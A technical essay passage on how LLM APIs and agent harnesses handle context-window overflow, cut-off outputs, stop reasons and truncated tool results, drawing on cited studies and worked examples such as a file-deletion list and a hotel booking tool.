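In the AWS post on context window overflow, Gucu describes every model's context window as "a first in, first out (FIFO) ring buffer", in which each new token displaces the oldest. If this were right, overflow would always remove tokens one at a time, beginning at the start of the system prompt.

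By default, OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs return an error when the input is too long, rather than dropping the oldest text. Some of the software around models does drop it. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can use a rolling first-in, first-out system, and LangChain's wrapper removes tokens from the start of the input. llama.cpp with context shift is similar, but it removes a large block at once. Software that drops the oldest messages often keeps the system prompt, as kani and the Prompt API do.

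A program outside the model decides what text it receives, so the model has no circular buffer that overwrites the oldest text with new text. The closest thing inside a model is sliding-window attention, in which some layers let each token draw directly on only a fixed number of recent tokens. Models that use it usually also have layers that can reach the whole input, and the older text stays in the input either way.

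During testing, a developer who expects garbled output because of the ring-buffer account may mistake a 400 error for a network fault and set the harness to retry. Each retry would send the same oversized input and get the same error.

### The same question under three policies

Gucu uses a toy example of a 20-token window, counting each word and line break as one token. The template begins with the instructions "You are a helpful bot. Answer the questions.", a line break and the label "Prompt:", which together take ten tokens. The user's question comes next, followed by two more template tokens, a line break and the label "Answer:". Gucu overflows the window with a malicious prompt, but a long, innocent question can also overflow it.

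Suppose the user asks, "Which state in the USA has the largest area, not counting water?" The question has 12 tokens, which brings the input to 24. The answer "It's Alaska." takes another two.

| Policy | Text the model receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest tokens | "bot. Answer the questions. Prompt: Which state in the USA has the largest area, not counting water? Answer:" | "It's Alaska." |
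| Refuse | Nothing | An error |
| Protect the system prompt and template, reserve two tokens for the answer, cut the start of the question | "You are a helpful bot. Answer the questions. Prompt: the largest area, not counting water? Answer:" | Perhaps "It's Russia." |

Under the first policy, the software drops "You are a helpful" to make the input fit. Each of the two answer tokens then pushes out one more input token, first "bot." and then "Answer". The answer is still right because the dropped words had almost no effect on it.

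That outcome is luck. If the ten opening tokens had been "Do not quote prices. Answer all the questions.", with the same line break and label, the four tokens dropped would have been "Do not quote prices." The model would have received a clear instruction to answer everything, with no sign that there had ever been an exception.

When an input is refused for being too long, the application can ask the user for a shorter question. In a 20-token window, if the instructions take ten tokens, the template takes two and two are reserved for the answer, six remain for the question, which is exactly enough for "Which US state is the largest?"

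The third policy keeps the instructions but cuts the question to its last six tokens. What remains doesn't mention a state or the USA, so Russia is a sensible answer to it. Protecting the system prompt is still a good idea, but it doesn't make truncation safe for the rest of the input. A rule that removes only whole messages would avoid this mistake, but since there is only one user message here, it would have nothing to remove and would have to refuse the input.

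### Why the output can turn to nonsense

The output in these examples stays grammatical, but overflow can also produce garbled text. This has two causes, which mainly affect people who run their own models.

The first is position. A model needs information about the order of the tokens, and many current models get it from rotary position embeddings (RoPE). The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and RoPE rotates pairs of those numbers by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model compares a token at position $m$ with an earlier one at position $n$, the difference in angle for pair $i$ is

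$$(m-n)\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is a fixed rate of rotation for that pair. If the model trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, it never had to interpret a distance of 10,000. Some of the resulting combinations of angles are new to it, and its predictions can become useless.

One way to stretch the range is linear scaling, listed in Debian's manual page for llama.cpp, which divides every position by a constant. With a factor of 4, the model treats position 16,000 as position 4,000, which is within the range it was trained on. But neighbouring tokens are then a quarter of a step apart, so the model has to make finer distinctions than it did in training. YaRN, another method on the same page, scales the slowly rotating pairs and leaves the fast ones largely unchanged. By default, llama.cpp takes the window size from the model file, so a user normally has to change a setting to go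 past the intended range.

The second reason is the loss of the first tokens. At each step, a part of the model called an attention head gives every available token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put the spare weight on the first few tokens, which are visible from every later position. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Suppose the sinks have 80% of the weight and the other tokens share 20%. If the server deletes the sinks from memory and continues generating, the remaining weights have to add up to 1, so each becomes five times as large, giving a lot of influence to tokens that should have almost none.

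Xiao, Tian and colleagues measured the effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They had Llama-2-13B predict a book of about 65,000 tokens, although Meta had trained the model on sequences of only 4,096. They scored it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a lower score is better.

| What the model could use | Perplexity |
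|---|---|
| All the text so far | 5,641 |
| Stored results for the latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| Stored results for the first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Recent text, processed afresh for each new token | 5.43 |

The table shows both problems. Keeping all the text took the model far beyond the positions it was trained on, while keeping only the latest tokens removed the sinks. Restoring the first four tokens lowered the perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40. Using four line breaks in their place gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. The method also numbers tokens by their position among the stored tokens rather than in the whole book, which keeps positions within the range the model was trained on.

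The result for recent text reprocessed from scratch is the most relevant to ordinary applications. When a harness drops old messages and sends the rest as a new request, the model processes the shortened input from its first token, which can then serve as an attention sink. This kind of garbled output occurs only when a server deletes tokens from its stored results partway through and then continues.

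Gucu recommends the paper's approach for long conversations, where it "might help to reduce context window size issues". The approach keeps the text readable, but the model still can't use anything the server has deleted, such as an instruction from page one. For an agent, readable text written without that instruction may even be worse than gibberish, which rarely forms a valid tool call.

Current software mostly avoids the problem. The main APIs reject input beyond the supported length, and llama.cpp now leaves context shift off unless the user enables it. Users who do can protect the start of the prompt with the "keep" option. Its default is 0, and −1 keeps the whole initial prompt. Some newer models have a built-in substitute for the sink. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, add a learned term to the denominator of the attention formula, so the weights a head gives to the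 tokens can add up to less than 1.

### Fluent answers from incomplete text

Truncation more often leads to a fluent answer based on incomplete text. Red Hat gives the example of a support assistant that asks questions the customer has already answered, or contradicts advice it gave ten minutes earlier. Red Hat adds that most systems truncate without raising an error. This is true of Ollama and many client libraries, but the main APIs do not silently truncate by default.

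An incomplete input usually still looks normal. If a teacher pastes in a marking scheme followed by a long essay, and the server keeps only the end, the model may receive just the last two pages and the list of references. It will probably write a competent commentary on those. The teacher might notice that the commentary ignores the marking scheme and conclude that the model is bad at following instructions.

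Token counts are a more reliable check than the style of the answer. In llama.cpp's test, the harness sends 301 tokens and the server reports processing 173. A gap like that is a good reason to stop an agent before it calls another tool. The harness has to allow for caching, though, because a server may not count tokens when it can reuse earlier work on them.

For an agent, it is best if every layer rejects a context that is too long rather than shortening it. That means leaving OpenAI's truncation setting on "disabled", leaving llama.cpp's context shift off, and checking whether the client library trims messages by itself. Ollama's API has separate options for truncating the history before generation and shifting it during generation, and a cautious developer would turn off both. The file-server agent would then have stopped with an error after about sixty tool calls, with the folder "scans-2019"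 still on the disk.

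## When the answer is cut off at the limit

Rejecting oversized inputs doesn't guarantee a complete answer, because the output can still reach its allowance or fill the rest of the context window. In the earlier budget example, the window fills first, after 22,500 tokens of output. With only 50,000 tokens of input, the answer could reach its allowance of 32,000 tokens before the server stopped it.

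In both cases the text stops abruptly. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *GVS5H*, a study of language models solving programming problems, that the server enforces the allowance but never puts it in the prompt. Unless the developer turns on a separate feature that makes a budget visible, the model has no cue to finish as the limit approaches.

### Stop reasons

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for the field that records why generation ended. Two mean that the answer is incomplete. The value is "max_tokens" when generation reached the output limit and "model_context_window_exceeded" when it filled the context window. The other five cover natural endings, tool requests, pauses, refusals and stop sequences chosen by the developer.

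All seven stop reasons arrive in successful responses. An HTTP status of 200 means only that the server processed the request and returned a response, which may be incomplete. Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason every time, but one of the sample programs on the same page runs the tools if the reason is "tool_use" and returns any other response as final. A developer who copied only that program would treat a cut-off answer as finished.

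OpenAI's Responses API sets the status of a cut response to "incomplete". It gives the reason as "max_output_tokens" whether the answer reached the output allowance or filled the context window. The harness can usually distinguish the two from the usage report, because an output well short of the allowance probably means the window was full. Individual messages also have a status, which can be "incomplete". The older Chat Completions API marks a cut response with a "finish_reason" of "length".

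These labels are occasionally wrong. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user set a limit of 200 tokens and got a cut-off answer with a status of "complete". Another thread, *Length Finish Reason Error despite not exceeding completion limit*, describes the opposite fault, a "length" error after only five tokens of output. In that case OpenAI's Python library raised an exception, which is safer than building a data object from the fragment. Both reports are isolated, but they are a good reason to check an answer's content as well as its label.

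When streaming a response, Anthropic's API sends the stop reason only after the text. A harness that runs tool calls as they arrive may therefore run them before it can detect that the response is incomplete. If the connection drops before the stop reason arrives, the harness should treat the response as cut off.

### What to do with a fragment

The limit can cut off a tool call partway through. Suppose the model requests the deletion of "/projects/exports-2017", and the text stops after "/projects". The call is broken JSON, which an ordinary parser rejects. But some parsers repair broken JSON by closing any open quotes and brackets, and the repaired call would delete the folder with every project in it. Anthropic advises sending the request again with a higher output limit. Calls that write files are more likely to reach the limit because they contain the whole text of the file, and a call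 that is cut off could overwrite a complete configuration file with half of one.

If the response contains several tool calls and only the last is broken, the harness should hold back the others too. The retry will probably request them again, and running them twice could do damage.

If the output limit cuts off a list between two lines, the result looks like a complete but shorter list. The harness can require a fixed closing line, such as "END OF LIST", and reject any list without it. This is more reliable than asking the model to count the items, since models miscount.

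A cutoff can remove a condition from a plan and leave the rest looking complete. A model might write, "Copy the customer table to the new server, switch the website over, then delete the old table, but only if the row counts match." If the text stops before "but", the plan still seems sensible but skips the check. The harness should wait for the whole plan before starting any step. It also helps to have the model state each condition before the action it governs, so that a cutoff is more likely to remove the action than the condition.

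A model can use its entire token allowance on reasoning and return no answer. In a developer's log from the forum thread *O1-mini model output '' with finish_reason of length*, an older OpenAI model used all 4,000 tokens this way. This is dangerous if a program treats the empty answer as a real one. For example, an agent that asks a second model to list any problems with a planned deletion could mistake an empty reply for approval.

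The harness also should not pick an action out of the unfinished reasoning, which may contain options that the model would have gone on to reject. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on maths problems with reasoning turned on and a 256-token limit. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens, leaving none for the answer. The model still scored 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program sometimes found the right number in the reasoning.

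### An invented example: the files to keep

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear the junk out of a folder of 400 files. The model writes a list of files to keep, and a script deletes everything that isn't on the list. If the model decides to keep 240 files, at about 20 tokens a line, the list needs about 4,800 tokens. The output limit is 4,096, so the list breaks off partway through line 205.

The script finds 204 complete names and a fragment that matches no file. It deletes the other 196 files, 160 as intended and 36 because their names were cut off. The list was in alphabetical order, so those 36 come from the end of the alphabet and include "tax-return-2024.pdf" and "wedding-video.mp4".

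Checking the stop reason would have prevented this, as would asking the model for the files to delete instead of the files to keep. The list of files to delete needs only 3,200 tokens, which fits within the limit, and if something had cut it short, the script would only have left some unwanted files in place. In general, a script should take no action on an item that is missing from the model's output.

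In a still safer design, the harness counts the 400 files in the folder, requires a "keep" or "delete" line for each one, and deletes nothing until it has all 400 decisions. These would take more than 8,000 tokens, so the harness would request them in batches of perhaps 100 files.

### When to retry, continue or stop

The right response depends on who will use the answer and whether the window has any room left.

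| Situation | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Cut tool call, list or plan, with room left in the window | Discard it and retry once with a larger allowance |
| The same, but the window is full | Shorten the input or split the task, then make a new call |
| Cut prose for a person to read | Continue it, or show it with a notice that it is incomplete |
| Reasoning with no answer | Retry with a larger allowance or a lower reasoning effort |
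| A second cut, or text that keeps repeating itself | Stop and report the failure |

To continue an answer, the harness sends back the original prompt and the partial text and asks the model to carry on. A sample program from Anthropic does this in up to three calls of 4,096 tokens each and joins the pieces. This works reasonably well for an essay but is riskier for structured data, because the model may repeat a line at the join or restart the structure. The sample also returns the joined text without warning if the third piece is cut off too, so the harness has to check the last stop reason itself. Continuing can't help when the window is full, because the partial answer becomes part of the next input.

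Retrying with a higher token limit sometimes fails because the model isn't close to finishing. Gao and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B 100 hard programming problems, five times each, with a limit of 250,000 tokens per answer. After 128,000 tokens, 150 of the 500 answers were unfinished, and only 26 of those finished within the 250,000 limit. Eight answers used up the whole limit without producing any code, and in one the model repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. If one retry with a much higher limit fails, another is unlikely to do better.

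Setting a high output limit from the start often adds very few tokens, because models usually stop on their own. When Verma raised the limit for Qwen3-8B from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, with reasoning turned off, the average answer grew from 290.4 tokens to 293.3. The limit still has to be low enough to stop a runaway answer before it uses too many tokens, and in an agent, a higher limit leaves less room for the history.

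### Why truncation can pass for a lack of ability

A cut answer usually scores as a wrong answer, so a model that runs out of room looks like one that can't do the task. The most useful check is the truncation rate, which Verma defines as the share of generations that stop because they reached the configured limit. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changed nothing but the limit:

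| Limit in tokens | Truncation rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Anyone who saw only the score at 128 tokens would conclude that the model can barely do school maths. The thresholds apply only to this model and these short problems, but the same method works for other models and tasks: the limit is raised on a sample of tasks until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops improving.

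The same problem affects comparisons of agents. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 178 real requests from users of a scientific agent service on each of nine models, for 1,602 runs. Three language models judged whether the scientist who sent the request would be satisfied without any follow-up. A majority of the judges predicted satisfaction for 47.4% of the runs that ended normally, and for none of the 224 that ended at a length limit.

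Truncation was concentrated in two models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was cut off in 64.6% of its runs and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in 52.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash were never cut off. Muse Spark satisfied a majority of the judges in 17% of its runs, compared with 25% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. None of Muse Spark's truncated runs succeeded, so its success rate among the runs it finished was about 36%. The overall score therefore depends on both how well a model does the work and how often it finishes. The higher rate doesn't show that Muse Spark is the better model, because the tasks it finished were probably the easier ones.

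The advertised window did not predict which models would truncate. Muse Spark and Gemini 3.6 Flash both have windows of 1,048,576 tokens. Google's Gemma 4 31B has the smallest window of the nine models, 262,144 tokens, but it truncated on 7.9% of its runs, while Grok 4.5, with a window of 500,000, truncated on 11.2%. Brueckner and colleagues attribute the differences to how fast a run uses up its window. The judges found long loops of near-identical failing commands in 30.5% of their assessments of Muse Spark, compared with 5.1% overall.

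That explanation may be incomplete. *K-Bench* describes the 224 runs as hitting a context window limit, but their recorded ending is "length", a label that can also mean an output limit. Muse Spark's median run made 11 tool calls in about two minutes. Each call would have to add about 95,000 tokens to fill a million-token window in 11 calls. This is possible if the model read large attachments whole, and the truncated runs may have been longer than the median. However, an output limit could well account for some of the truncated runs.

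The *K-Bench* totals also show why relying on stop reasons alone is risky. *K-Bench* counts 258 runs as truncated, but only 248 ended in something other than a normal stop, so at least ten truncated runs must have been labeled as normal stops.

Truncation doesn't explain every low score. Gao and colleagues collected 500 answers per model with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The two GPT-5.6 models never hit the limit, while Claude Fable 5 hit it 3 times, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 11 times, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 51 times and Qwen3.8-27B 150 times. Qwen3.8-27B solved 66.8% of the problems at that limit and 70.0% at 250,000 tokens. Only 35 of its answers contained no code, because in many of the truncated answers it had already written a full solution and then kept rechecking it. Most of its failures were ordinary wrong answers. Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, scored only 70.4% even though it was never cut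 off.

### Runs that end midway through a series of actions

An agent's run can also end after it has carried out only some of its actions. In *K-Bench*, 10 runs ended during tool use and 14 in an error, and the harness didn't retry any of them. The judges reported missing output files in 65% of their assessments of truncated runs. Brueckner and colleagues call such a run a total loss and argue that harnesses should save intermediate files, since longer limits alone won't solve the problem.

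The harness built by Gao and colleagues keeps the plan, the notes and the current solution in files, and gives each call one small task and a fresh context. If a call hits the limit, another short call summarises the partial reasoning so that its ideas aren't lost. With Qwen3.8-27B, 108 of 3,235 calls (3.3%) hit the 128,000-token limit, compared with 30% when the model had to solve each problem in a single call. The harness produced some code for every problem, and the score rose from 66.8% to 92.4%. Problems for which the single call had produced no code contributed 5.6 of the 25.6 points, so saving work from truncation accounts for only part of the gain. Across the models tested, the method used about three times as many output tokens.

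Saved files are enough to resume a programming task, because rewriting a file on the agent's own disk does no harm, but not if the agent also acts on the outside world. Suppose an agent has to email 60 invoices, and its run ends after it has sent 37. If the harness restarts the task from the beginning, 37 customers will get a second invoice and some of them will pay twice.

To avoid this, the harness needs to keep a record of completed steps outside the model's context. Before each action, the harness writes down what it is about to do, with a unique number, and afterwards it adds the result. On restarting, it skips every step with a result. If a step has an entry but no result, the run may have ended just before the action took place or just after, so the harness has to check elsewhere, such as in the sent folder for an email. If it can't find out whether an irreversible action took place,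 it should ask a person before repeating the action.

Some actions are safe to repeat, which makes recovery much simpler. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding £50 to an account twice adds £100. Developers can often make an action like the second safe to repeat, for instance by writing the new balance instead of the amount to add, provided nothing else changes the account in the meantime. For payments, the harness can send the step's unique number with the request, so that a service that supports this can recognise and ignore duplicates.

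Long runs also benefit from checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's files and its record of steps, saved when no action is half done. The harness should write each new file under a temporary name and rename it only when complete, so that a half-written file is never mistaken for a finished one. A checkpoint must also include the exact words of the original task and any standing instructions. Otherwise, the restarted agent may have a record of the invoices it sent but not of the manager's request to leave one customer out.

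A turn can stop early without having failed. Anthropic's API returns "pause_turn" when tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, reach their limit, which is ten rounds by default. The harness continues the turn by sending the response back unchanged. If the tools ran in a container (a temporary workspace on the server), the harness must also send back the container's ID, or the files from earlier in the turn are lost. A response with the stop reason "tool_use" may also include a server tool call that hasn't run yet. Anthropic doesn't flag these calls separately, so the harness has to look for a result with the same ID before it records the call as done.

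## Tool results too large to pass to the model

Many harnesses shorten long tool results before the model receives them, so an agent can act on incomplete text even when its context window is nearly empty. The harness may discard the rest of the data or save it to a file that the model never opens. A developer can cut the result at a fixed length, cut it by whole records, return it in pages, store it and pass a reference, or let the model search it with code.

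### Why one result can fill the window

The length of a tool result depends on the data behind the tool, and the model usually can't predict it when making the call. A request for a list of customers is the same whether a company has 20 customers or 20 million. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. Results exceeded 8,000 tokens in 37% of calls that listed a project's larger planned pieces of work and in 28% of calls that fetched the text of a proposed code change.

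Harnesses cap results well below the size of the window to leave room for later steps, reduce context rot and limit costs. Without caching, a 60,000-token result that stays in the history for 20 more calls adds 1.2 million input tokens to the bill.

Several results can also arrive at once. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut each result to 24,000 characters and ran up to eight read-only tools in parallel. Eight results of that length come to roughly 48,000 tokens, more than the study's smallest window of 32,000 tokens.

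### Cutting by characters and by rows

Suppose a hotel asks an agent to cancel tonight's unpaid bookings. The booking tool returns a list of bookings that were unpaid this morning, followed by a list of guests who have since paid by phone:

```
{"unpaid":[{"room":12,"guest":"Ali"},{"room":15,"guest":"Bea"},{"room":21,"guest":"Cho"},{"room":30,"guest":"Dev"}],"paid_by_phone":[{"room":15,"guest":"Bea"}]}
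```

This result has 160 characters. If the harness has a limit of 100 and keeps the beginning, the model receives:

```
{"unpaid":[{"room":12,"guest":"Ali"},{"room":15,"guest":"Bea"},{"room":21,"guest":"Cho"},{"room":30,
```

The text is no longer valid JSON, and nothing in it shows that there was a second list. Bea's booking looks unpaid, so the agent cancels it.

A harness that cuts by rows keeps whole records from each list and reports how many it left out. This version has 98 characters:

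```
{"unpaid":[{"room":12,"guest":"Ali"}],"paid_by_phone":[{"room":15,"guest":"Bea"}],"unpaid_more":3}
```

The agent receives fewer bookings than before, but it can safely cancel Ali's and then ask for the other three.

Cutting by rows can still mislead the agent if the list of exceptions is too long. If 20 guests had paid by phone and the harness kept only the first, the other 19 would look unpaid. The agent should then cancel nothing until it has the complete list. The tool would be safer if it put the payment status in each booking's record, so that a cut removed the booking and its status together. Better still, the tool could return only the unpaid bookings, which would also shorten the result.

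### An agent that lost a third of its tool results

In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured this kind of loss in an agent that diagnosed faults from Linux kernel traces, which are detailed logs of operating system activity. They had injected the faults themselves, so they knew the right answers. Across 720 runs, the largest prompt had about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of a 400,000-token window. But the harness limited tool results to 6,000 characters, very roughly 1,500 tokens. It cut 3,827 of the 11,189 results, and every cut result became invalid JSON.

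The harness always wrote a result's fields in the same order and kept only the beginning when it cut a result, so a field's position determined whether it reached the model. In the 742 calls whose results were cut, one list of containers (isolated groups of processes) reached the model 4.7% of the time, while another list in the same results reached it 99.3% of the time.

A faulty process that started during the trace appeared in the early list, which nearly always survived, while one that was already running when the trace began appeared only in the late list. The agent scored 40 to 55 out of 60 on the first kind of fault and 0 to 24 on the second. The researchers had previously attributed this gap to the limits of what kernel traces can show.

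The same cut was also applied to a trace from a real deployment with 21 containers, in which one service was short of processor time. The listing had 33,370 characters. The cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which contained the evidence.

A developer could easily miss this fault in testing, because short results pass through intact. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results from 31 runs, the cut affected 2.5% of all calls but half of the process listings. A repaired version that cut by rows broke none of them.

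### Whether the cut caused wrong answers

To test whether the cut caused the wrong answers, the researchers put it back and kept the model, tools and tasks the same. They needed this controlled experiment because the overlap between missing data and wrong answers doesn't prove that one caused the other. They had also added two analysis tools when they repaired the cut, so any later improvement could have come from those. The results below are for faults whose cause started during the trace. "Yield" is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran.

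| Version of the harness | Correct | Median tool calls | Median computations | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts by rows | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Cuts at a fixed length | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cuts at a fixed length, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Reverses the fields without cutting | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 |

Accuracy was essentially unchanged, but the agent did more work. With the original field order, the harness broke a median of 27 results per run, and the agent made 28% more tool calls. With the fields reversed, the agent made 43% more calls, ran twice as many computations and used 14% more input tokens. It still recorded a median of 11 findings in both cases.

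Sehgal and colleagues predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because it removed the culprit from every listing the model received. The agent still found the culprit, which produced 14% of all kernel events and so appeared near the top of every table the agent sorted, in the part that truncation keeps. The researchers concluded that truncation first makes the agent do extra work, and leads to wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to reach the evidence.

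The deployment trace was a better test of that idea, because the faulty service was one of five Java containers that each produced only about 1.4% of events. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the old cut. The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are tiny. If the cut had no effect, all three correct answers would still fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time.

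Sehgal and colleagues leave open whether the cut caused the difference in accuracy across the 720 runs. They studied one harness, one model and one type of task, and the controlled experiment used only five recordings for each type of fault. They also wrote the faulty code themselves. The evidence that the cut destroys data and wastes work is much stronger than the evidence that it causes wrong answers.

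Their first scoring program also nearly misled them, because it counted any mention of the culprit as a correct answer. It gave one version of the harness 14 out of 15 when the real score was 2. Similar tests should score only the answer the agent commits to.

### The same cut in other frameworks

Sehgal and colleagues also read the code that handles tool results in seven agent frameworks and found that two cut results by position. LangChain's core library keeps the first 500 characters of a serialised tool output, while smolagents removes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Removing the middle preserves the end of a log, where the error message often is, but it breaks JSON just as badly as cutting off the end.

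Three frameworks don't truncate tool results, so a large result enters the context window in full. Another truncates only its own tracing data. The last has a shell command tool that truncates output by whole lines and notifies the model when it does.

A developer can test a harness for this fault without calling a model. The test gives the harness a result several times longer than the limit, then checks that the output is still valid, contains every top-level field and includes a note about the missing records.

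### Returning pages on request

If the harness keeps the full result, it can send the first part and let the agent ask for more. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications, cut any result longer than 100,000 characters but saved the original. The agent had tools to search the saved text and read it in pages of 10,000 characters, about 2,500 tokens of English.

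Depending on the model, roughly 15% to 35% of runs included a result over the limit. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, although a few did about as well as in their other runs. Li and colleagues report that tasks with long results were often simple, such as comparing prices, but that most models got stuck trying to process the text. The runs with long results came from different tasks from the other runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from other differences. It also doesn't show whether paging helped, because every model had the paging tools.

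Paging limits the size of each result but not the total. A million-character file has 100 such pages, and an agent that reads them all adds about 250,000 tokens to its history unless the harness removes earlier pages. When the agent needs only a few facts, searching the file is more useful than reading it in order.

Pages can also shift while the agent is working. Suppose a tool returns 50 records per page, and the agent deletes all 50 on page one before requesting page two. If the tool renumbers the remaining records, page two starts at the original record 101, and the agent skips records 51 to 100. Reading every page from one saved copy of the results avoids this.

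### Storing the result and passing a reference

Sometimes the model doesn't need to read the result. In the IBM experiment with the molecule, the agent had to pass a grid of about two million numbers to a second tool, which looked for molecules with similar grids. Labate and colleagues solved the problem by storing the grid outside the context and giving the model a short reference to it, which they call a memory pointer.

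Each tool has a wrapper that replaces any reference in the model's arguments with the stored value before running the tool. If the output is large, the wrapper stores it under a new reference and returns that reference with instructions for using it. If the output has several named parts, the wrapper stores each one separately, so the model can pass on the grid without the output's other fields. Another tool retrieves the final answer for the user.

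Over 50 runs, the molecule task took an average of 1,234 tokens and 34 seconds with references. Labate and colleagues estimated 20.8 million tokens for the ordinary method by replacing the reference in their logs with the real grid. They also tested both methods on a safety data sheet short enough to fit in the window, and references reduced the average from 6,411 tokens to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11. They measured only tokens and time, so the results don't show whether references changed how often the agent was right.

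A reference is enough when another tool can process the stored value. If the user had asked the agent what was unusual about the grid, the model could not have answered from the reference alone. Labate and colleagues leave for future work a way to give agents access to selected parts of a stored value.

Many harnesses save the result as a file that the model can open, but then the model has to open the right file. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* with a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. The harness either put the simulator's report in the context or saved it and returned a table of contents, from which the agent could choose lines to read. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no clear change.

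The drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant by itself, so the researchers tried a stricter comparison. They stopped its runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once with the table of contents and once without it. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the table of contents, even though the simulation was identical.

The three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually answered from another file they had told the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the other file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 dropped the last two digits and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

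Instructing the models to round correctly did not help, but when they were instructed to answer from the report, the GPT models skipped it in less than 2% of runs and GPT-5.2 returned to its original accuracy. Putting reports of up to 100,000 characters directly in the context, and using the table of contents only for longer ones, also helped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A harness that saves results to files should therefore tell the agent which file to answer from. Developers can check whether the agent complied by logging which files it opens.

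### Letting the model search the text with code

A recursive language model is a harness that keeps a long text outside the context and lets the model work on it by writing programs. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the harness loads the text into a Python session as a variable and gives the model only basic information, such as the text's length and first few words. The model then writes code to search the text or split it into parts, and the harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output.

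The code can also call a language model on any part of the text. For example, a loop can use a cheaper model to check whether each of 1,000 documents mentions a certain company and save the answers in another variable. The main model can then count or filter those answers with more code, without reading the documents itself. The run ends when the code stores a final answer.

The method was designed for long prompts, but it works equally well for a tool result that the harness has saved. The tests used GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls made by the code. The scores below are out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

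| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Answer questions about a codebase | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Classify and count nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

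The inputs for the last two tasks fit easily within GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens, so the method can help even without an overflow. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because the researchers saved money by using the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries.

Much of the benefit on the longest task came from moving the text out of the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on the 1,000 documents when the text was in a file, slightly more than the recursive model. It scored only 4.8 on comparing pairs. A coding agent with a search tool may therefore be enough to find a few facts, but tasks that need a judgement about every entry benefit from the extra model calls.

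The cost is hard to predict. On the counting task, it averaged $0.43 per question with a standard deviation of $0.85. The median run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab leave safeguards against runaway calls for future work, so a developer using the method should set a limit on calls or spending.

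The main model also has to write working code, and Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5. When the researchers allowed its calls to write code and make further calls, its score on the counting task fell from 48.0 to 26.0.

AWS's *Break the context window barrier with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reports a test of the method on Claude models, using a code sandbox that AWS sells. On 15 questions about financial reports, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 10 correctly with a million-token window and 12 with the recursive method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 10 either way. On 50 questions about codebases, Opus 4.6 improved from 22 correct answers to 37.

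Most of the improvement on code may come from being able to attempt the longest questions. With the million-token window, Opus could process only 30 of the 50 questions, and it answered 73% of those correctly. The recursive method answered 74% of all 50 correctly. AWS reports that runs took from about 10 seconds to several minutes, which is too slow for some live applications.

### Whether agents ask for the rest

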